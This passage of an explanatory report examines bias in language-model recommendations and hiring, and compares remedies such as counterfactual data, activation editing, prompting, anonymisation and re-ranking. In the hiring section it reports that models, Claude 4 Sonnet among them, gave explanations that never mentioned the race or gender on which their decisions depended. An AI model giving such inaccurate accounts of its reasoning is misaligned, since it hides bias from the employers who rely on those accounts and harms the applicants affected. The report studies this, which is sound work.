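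Legal protection against discrimination is patchier for consumer goods. EU directives ban race and sex discrimination in access to goods and services, but the one on sex exempts media content and advertising. US federal law bars shops from refusing customers because of race but has no general ban on sex discrimination in retail sales, though some states go further. Suggesting different gifts for a niece than for a nephew probably doesn't deny anyone access to goods.

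For brands, US and EU consumer law restricts deceptive practices, including hidden paid placement. Competition law limits how dominant companies can favour their own products, and the EU's Digital Markets Act bans such favouritism in rankings on services the European Commission has designated. Zac and Gal point out that consumer law traditionally deals with false claims, omissions and recognisable advertising, while a chatbot can steer people through which products it mentions and how it describes them. If a model recommends DeWalt only because of what it learned in training, without payment or common ownership, the recommendation probably breaks none of these rules.

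## What reduces the bias, and at what cost

Developers can change a model's training text, its post-training or the numbers inside the finished model. Shops and employers can instruct the model, hide names from it or reorder its results, and users can reword their requests. Most of these remedies reduced bias in some tests, but several increased it in others, and few studies checked whether the recommendations stayed useful.

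### Changing the training text

A developer can rebalance the training sources, for example by including more text by underrepresented writers, but the effects are hard to predict. When Yahia's team compared data mixtures, leaving out Reddit improved some bias scores and worsened another.

Counterfactual data augmentation is more precise. The developer adds a copy of each relevant sentence with the gendered words swapped. In the earlier example, 100 text windows paired "nurse" with "she" and 20 with "he". Adding a swapped copy of each window gives 120 with each pronoun, and a model that matches the text gives each pronoun a probability of 50%. The retraining experiments with Pythia and OLMo 2, which replaced pronouns instead of adding copies, reduced gender bias in small models.

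When gendered words are swapped, the training text no longer reflects that most nurses are women, which a model needs to know to answer questions about the workforce. Automatic swaps also create false sentences, such as "he gave birth to his second child", and leave in place stereotypes that don't depend on a pronoun. Race is harder to swap because few words mark it as regularly as pronouns mark gender, and exchanging "Black" and "white" in a passage about segregation would falsify history. Swapping brand names would attach real reviews to the wrong products. A developer could instead remove some text about famous brands, but there seems to be no published test of how that changes recommendations.

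Developers can also use augmented data in a later round of training, which costs less than repeating pretraining. But *Can Fairness Be Prompted?* (Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro, 2026) points out that such methods need a lot of computing power and access to the model's parameters, which ordinary users don't have.

### Rewarding less stereotyped answers

In post-training, developers can write example answers that ignore irrelevant details about a person, or have raters mark the less stereotyped of two answers as better. Training then makes the model more likely to give answers like these. This can work well for blatant stereotypes. In OpenAI's study of first names, reinforcement learning removed most of the harmful gender stereotypes.

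But raters can only penalise what they notice. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) compared a pretrained model with its post-trained version. Post-training reduced open agreement with racist statements, but when the model had to assign "black" or "white" to negative words, the share assigned to "black" rose from 64.1% to 91.4% (random assignment would give 50%). When the prompts contained names that signalled race, the share was only 38.5%.

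The study's explanation is that the post-trained model treats "black" and "white" as colours when the context is ambiguous, so it doesn't apply what it has learned about avoiding racism. If that is right, part of the 91.4% may reflect associations with dark and light rather than with people. The result is still a warning for recommendations, because shoppers rarely make it explicit that race is involved in a request.

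Post-training can also overshoot, as the hiring tests that favoured women and Black candidates suggest.

### Removing the signal inside the model

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested instructions against bias and then a change to the model's internals. The researchers changed the names on 111 real CVs from information technology to signal a Black or white, male or female candidate, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness principles.

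In this simple setting, the instructions kept the racial gap in interview rates to about 2 percentage points or less for all four open models. The researchers then added the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, as a real employer might. With Meta's description, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points, and gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures are averages over the four instructions, and some gaps reached 15 points with individual instructions. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black and female candidates.

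The gap in the Meta test disappeared when the commercial models had to explain their reasoning before deciding, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The explanations never mentioned race or gender, so an employer who read them to check for bias would have missed it. Karvonen and Marks looked closely at 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision depended on the candidate's race or gender, and found no mention of this in its explanations.

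The bias stayed about the same when the researchers deleted phrases from Meta's page, such as "people from all backgrounds", that might have encouraged the models to favour minorities. They did not find out why a company description has such an effect.

Their internal remedy, affine concept editing, changes the activations inside the model. The researchers took a separate set of invented scenarios and calculated the average activations for Black and for white people. The difference between the two averages gives a direction that represents race. They adjusted it for how much each number normally varies, scaled it to a length of 1, and found the midpoint between the two groups. While the model read a CV, they moved every activation to that midpoint:

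v′ = v − (v·u − b) u

Here v is the original activation, u is the direction, v·u is the activation's position along it, and b is the midpoint. Suppose the average position is 6 for white candidates and 2 for Black ones, so that b is 4. Activations at 6 and at 2 both move to 4, and whatever they encode in other directions stays the same. Karvonen and Marks did this for race and gender at every layer. Setting the position to 0 instead would also have removed the difference, but in early trials it left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

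The edit reduced the gaps to under 1 percentage point in most tests and under 2.5 points in all of them, including those with company descriptions. Average acceptance rates in settings without bias changed by at most 1.8 points. The table shows the drop in general ability, measured by MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

| Model | Score before the edit | Score after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% |
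| Gemma 2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% |

This is the best result for any remedy in hiring, and most of these losses are small. But exam scores don't measure whether the edited models still picked the best-qualified candidates. The tests also left out detailed job descriptions and compared only Black candidates with white candidates and male candidates with female candidates.

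The same idea failed in a test of recommendations. In *Fair on the Surface?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) gave models a person's reading or viewing history, told them the user was a woman in one run and a man in another, and compared the two lists of ten suggestions. They scored the difference from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists with no items in common. Then they subtracted the gender signal from the five layers where it was strongest.

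| Model and recommendations | Difference before | Difference after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, films | 0.400 | 0.499 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, books | 0.381 | 0.588 |
| Qwen3-32B, films | 0.359 | 0.764 |

The models' internal representations of requests for women and men had become more alike. In Qwen3-32B, the difference between these representations fell to about an eighth of its original size, but the recommendations for women and men differed twice as much as before.

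The studies may conflict because Lu and colleagues removed the signal instead of moving it to a midpoint, and because their models had to write ten titles instead of answering yes or no. A disturbance too small to change a yes to a no can still replace many titles in a list. The edit may therefore have made the lists less stable in general rather than more sensitive to gender. Comparing lists from requests reworded without changing their meaning, before and after the edit, would help settle this.

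Information about gender can also survive an attempt to remove it. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), the strongest intervention on Llama 2 7B replaced one gender's signal with the other's. A newly trained classifier still recovered the original gender in 63.3% of cases, down from 78.1%. Accuracy in identifying people's professions fell by 6.7 percentage points, though a weaker version of the intervention left it essentially unchanged.

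Internal edits can even extend a stereotype to more people. *LoRA for Gender-Inclusive Rewriting and Activation Steering for Counter-Narrative Generation* (2026) used one to rewrite 47 biased statements with a small Gemma 3 model. The edited model changed "Boys are careless" to "People of all gender identities lack awareness and responsibility," which removed the reference to boys but applied the insult to everyone.

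### Asking for fair recommendations

Anyone can add an instruction to a prompt at almost no cost. Das and Sakib (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations*, asked GPT-3.5 to recommend 25 films, songs or books to people such as "a 40-year-old female chef". They then added a sentence asking for recommendations "inclusive of various demographic and cultural groups". In another version, GPT listed 200 supposedly neutral titles of each kind, and they gave the model the ten most relevant to each request.

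To measure bias, they trained a classifier to guess a person's group from the number of recommendations in one genre. The score is the share of one group that the classifier labeled correctly, minus the share of the other group that it mistook for the first. A score of 0 means the number of recommendations didn't distinguish the groups, and 1 means it separated them perfectly.

| Recommendations compared | Original | With instruction | With list |
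|---|---|---|---|
| Romantic films, women and men | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Science fiction films, North Americans and South Asians | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Biographies, comedians and writers | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.14 |
| Electronic dance music, Oceanians and East Asians | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Hip-hop, people aged 20 and 60 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.28 |

Both methods often helped, but neither worked for every genre. The increase for hip-hop is uncertain, because the classifier's accuracy fell slightly in the same comparison. Das and Sakib did not measure whether people would like the recommendations. Their requests included almost no information about a person's taste, so the model had little to use except the stereotype. The curated list also makes answers more similar by narrowing the choice, whether or not its titles are neutral.

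Rotar and colleagues used more realistic requests for job and news recommendations, which included ten items from the person's history. They replaced "this user" with "her", "him" or "them", or with an age-related role such as "a senior citizen". They then tried three instructions on three small models. In the best case, telling Llama 3.1 8B to consider possible biases reduced a measure of unequal treatment by age in its job recommendations from 0.208 to 0.054, a 74% drop.

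The results for gender varied by model. For each pronoun, the researchers measured how similar the job recommendations were to those for "this user", then took the gap between the most and least similar. An instruction that named gender as the bias to avoid lowered this gap from 0.077 to 0.027 for Llama but raised it from 0.061 to 0.180 for Gemma 2 9B. In news recommendations, the same instruction led to many more stories about women's achievements and women's sport for "her", while the lists for "him" and "them" stayed much the same. Mentioning gender evidently made it more prominent in the recommendations. An instruction can also change a model's explanations more than its behavior, as happened when Luca's team asked for unbiased guesses from purchase histories.

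### Asking for less popular items

Lichtenberg, Buchholz and Schwöbel (2024), in *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems*, tested whether instructions could reduce popularity bias in models that are now several generations old. They gave each model the films a user had watched and asked for ten more. They measured bias as the average logarithm of the recommended films' number of ratings minus the same average for the watched films, so a score of 0 means the two averages match. GPT-4 scored 0.392 without a special instruction. Since e^0.392 ≈ 1.5, its recommendations typically had 1.5 times as many ratings as the films the user had watched.

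The models were given a mild instruction to match the usual popularity of the user's films, and a strong one to recommend niche films and avoid blockbusters. The table gives the popularity of the suggestions relative to that of the user's own films. The hit rate in brackets measures how well the suggestions matched films the user had rated that were not in the prompt.

| Model | No instruction | Mild instruction | Strong instruction |
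|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.5 (8.1%) | 1.4 (6.5%) | 0.4 (0.5%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.0 (6.7%) | 1.5 (5.2%) | 0.5 (0.9%) |
| Claude 2.1 | 1.5 (5.4%) | 1.2 (4.4%) | 0.7 (2.0%) |
| Claude 1 | 1.8 (5.7%) | 1.7 (5.9%) | 0.7 (1.0%) |

The mild instruction reduced the bias a little and usually lowered accuracy somewhat. The strong one overcorrected and eliminated most of the hits. Part of that loss is an artefact, because the database contained only about 10,000 films and a good suggestion from outside it counted as a miss. With the strong instruction, about a third of GPT-3.5's suggestions matched no film in the database.

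Even without instructions, most of these models favoured popular films less than conventional recommender systems did. That average may not hold for brands. *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026), an audit of 37,000 runs, found that well-known brands were easy to reach and the least known almost impossible, with no gradual decline between them.

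Asking for "diverse" recommendations is vague, and models often respond with popular titles from different genres. *Bridging Semantic Understanding and Popularity Bias with LLMs* (Luo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared this request with a prompt that stated whether the user preferred popular or niche items and asked for more of that kind. It counted the most popular 20% of items as popular and the rest as niche. The table shows the results for books. Coverage is the share of all niche books that appeared in at least one user's list, and mean reciprocal rank measures how high the first relevant book ranked.

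| Prompt | Qwen-max: coverage | Qwen-max: mean reciprocal rank | Llama: coverage | Llama: mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 69.6% | 0.026 | 31.9% | 0.341 |
| Request for diversity | 81.3% | 0.009 | 62.8% | 0.144 |
| User's preference stated | 81.8% | 0.035 | 73.8% | 0.330 |

Both prompts brought in more niche books. The request for diversity also pushed relevant books down the list, but stating the preference largely avoided this. Luo and colleagues report even larger gains in accuracy for films. Those results provide little evidence about people with unusual tastes, because only 9 of the 138,493 film users counted as preferring niche titles at the same threshold.

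### Hiding names and brands

Removing names from the input keeps them from affecting the model's recommendations. An employer can delete names and pronouns from CVs. A shop can replace brand names with "product 1" and "product 2", have the model rank the descriptions, and restore the names before the shopper sees them.

Other details in a CV can reveal what the software has hidden. Karvonen and Marks added one line to anonymised CVs saying that the applicant belonged to a college's alumni network. The models favoured applicants with ties to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those with ties to Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. Colleges also differ in prestige, but the models were probably reacting to race, because the internal edit for race reduced the gap even though the researchers had built it from unrelated scenarios with explicit signals.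 Deleting the college would remove the clue but also a real qualification. Dialect in a cover letter would be even harder to remove without rewriting the applicant's words.

Removing a brand's name can also leave traces that identify the maker, such as a slogan, a patented feature or a characteristic model number. Phrases from L.L.Bean's marketing, for example, were usually enough to make models name the company. Hiding the name also removes useful information, such as a company's history of repairs or recalls, and it helps only when the model ranks products that someone has supplied.

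A shop can instead leave the brand names in and give the model better facts. In *Incumbent Advantage*, a small advantage in price or rating was often enough for models to choose an unknown skincare brand over a known one. But invented evidence can have the same effect. The paper tested fake clinical trials and also made-up signs of popularity, such as customer testimonials. With the popularity claims, the unknown brand won 50.7% of comparisons overall, ranging from 7% with Claude to 81% with Gemini. If a shop adds claims without checking them, the model may therefore favour dishonest sellers instead of famous brands.

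### Reserving places on the list

Re-ranking changes the order of a model's results without changing the model. Conventional recommender systems have used it for years, and Rotar and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi on fairness in LinkedIn's job-candidate search. One common rule guarantees a group of items a minimum share of the visible places.

Suppose a shop has ten cordless drills, each with a relevance score from 0 to 1, and shows the top five. A new rule gives lesser-known brands at least two of these places. The software keeps the three most relevant drills and fills the other two places with the most relevant remaining drills from lesser-known brands.

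| Drill | Brand | Relevance | Old place | New place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Well known | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| B | Well known | 0.92 | 2 | 2 |
| C | Well known | 0.90 | 3 | 3 |
| D | Well known | 0.88 | 4 | 6 |
| E | Well known | 0.85 | 5 | 7 |
| F | Less known | 0.82 | 6 | 4 |
| G | Well known | 0.80 | 7 | 8 |
| H | Less known | 0.79 | 8 | 5 |
| I | Well known | 0.70 | 9 | 9 |
| J | Well known | 0.60 | 10 | 10 |

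Old average of the first five = (0.95 + 0.92 + 0.90 + 0.88 + 0.85) / 5 = 0.900

New average of the first five = (0.95 + 0.92 + 0.90 + 0.82 + 0.79) / 5 = 0.876

Average relevance falls by 0.024, or 2.7%, and the less known brands' share of the visible places rises from 0% to 40%. Their share of attention may rise less. The fourth and fifth places together receive only 28% of attention if it falls with position as 1/log₂(position + 1), a common assumption in search engine research. The browsing studies by Iannelli and Ai suggest that position matters less in chatbots, because brands later in an answer gained about as much as the first.

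The loss in relevance depends on how relevant the promoted products are. If drill H had a relevance of only 0.40, average relevance would fall by 0.102, or 11%. A shop can limit the loss by setting a minimum relevance score, so that a well-known brand keeps its place when no lesser-known brand meets the minimum.

The scores may themselves contain brand bias. If the model had underrated F and H by 0.05 each because its training data contained little about their makers, the true average after re-ranking would be 0.896, and the shopper would lose almost nothing. An independent measure of quality would show whether the scores are biased, but shops often don't have one.

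Employers have less freedom to re-rank job applicants. In the United States, they may not adjust employment test scores by race or sex, so a re-ranking rule that is harmless for products such as drills could be illegal for applicants.

### When a correction makes the advice worse

Some requests, such as the one for a conditioner for coiled hair, need information that a remedy may remove. Karvonen and Marks aimed to stop race and gender from affecting a model's decisions without erasing all of its information about them, but they tested only hiring. A company that uses one model for several purposes could switch their edit on when the model screens job applicants and off when it answers questions about hair.

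Reducing popularity bias can also conflict with what shoppers want. Monaco and colleagues note that favouring well-known brands may suit the average consumer, even though it could concentrate markets and give everyone the same few suggestions. Lichtenberg and colleagues consider it acceptable to recommend popular items more often if they are more relevant to the user. On that view, a chatbot should recommend blockbusters to someone who loves them rather than aim for equal exposure.

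Correcting a bias requires knowing its direction as well as its size. An employer who wrongly assumes that a model discriminates against women and tells it to give them extra consideration could widen a gap that already favours them. The same model may still suggest lower salaries to women, and a correction in their favour would help there. A correction that works for one task therefore needs testing again before it is used for another.

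### What developers, shops and users can do

Only the developer can change a model's pretraining. Editing its activations requires access to its parameters, which any company running its own copy of an open model has. Developers can also test fairness with the long prompts that employers and shops use, since Karvonen and Marks's results show that short test prompts can be misleading.

A shop or employer that uses a model can run swap tests on its own complete prompt, including the company description, and repeat them whenever the prompt or model changes. It can also hide names from the model while it ranks, check sellers' claims before adding them to product descriptions, and reserve places for new sellers whose products are good enough. All of this takes staff time, and the reserved places may cost some sales.

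Users can do less, but stating their needs or a tight budget often helps, as Malthouse and colleagues and the Italian audit found. Someone who prefers small makers can say so and name a few they like, which is more specific than asking for "diverse" options. When asking for salary advice, a user can leave out their name and gender and repeat the question in several new conversations, though the chatbot may still take the name from the account.
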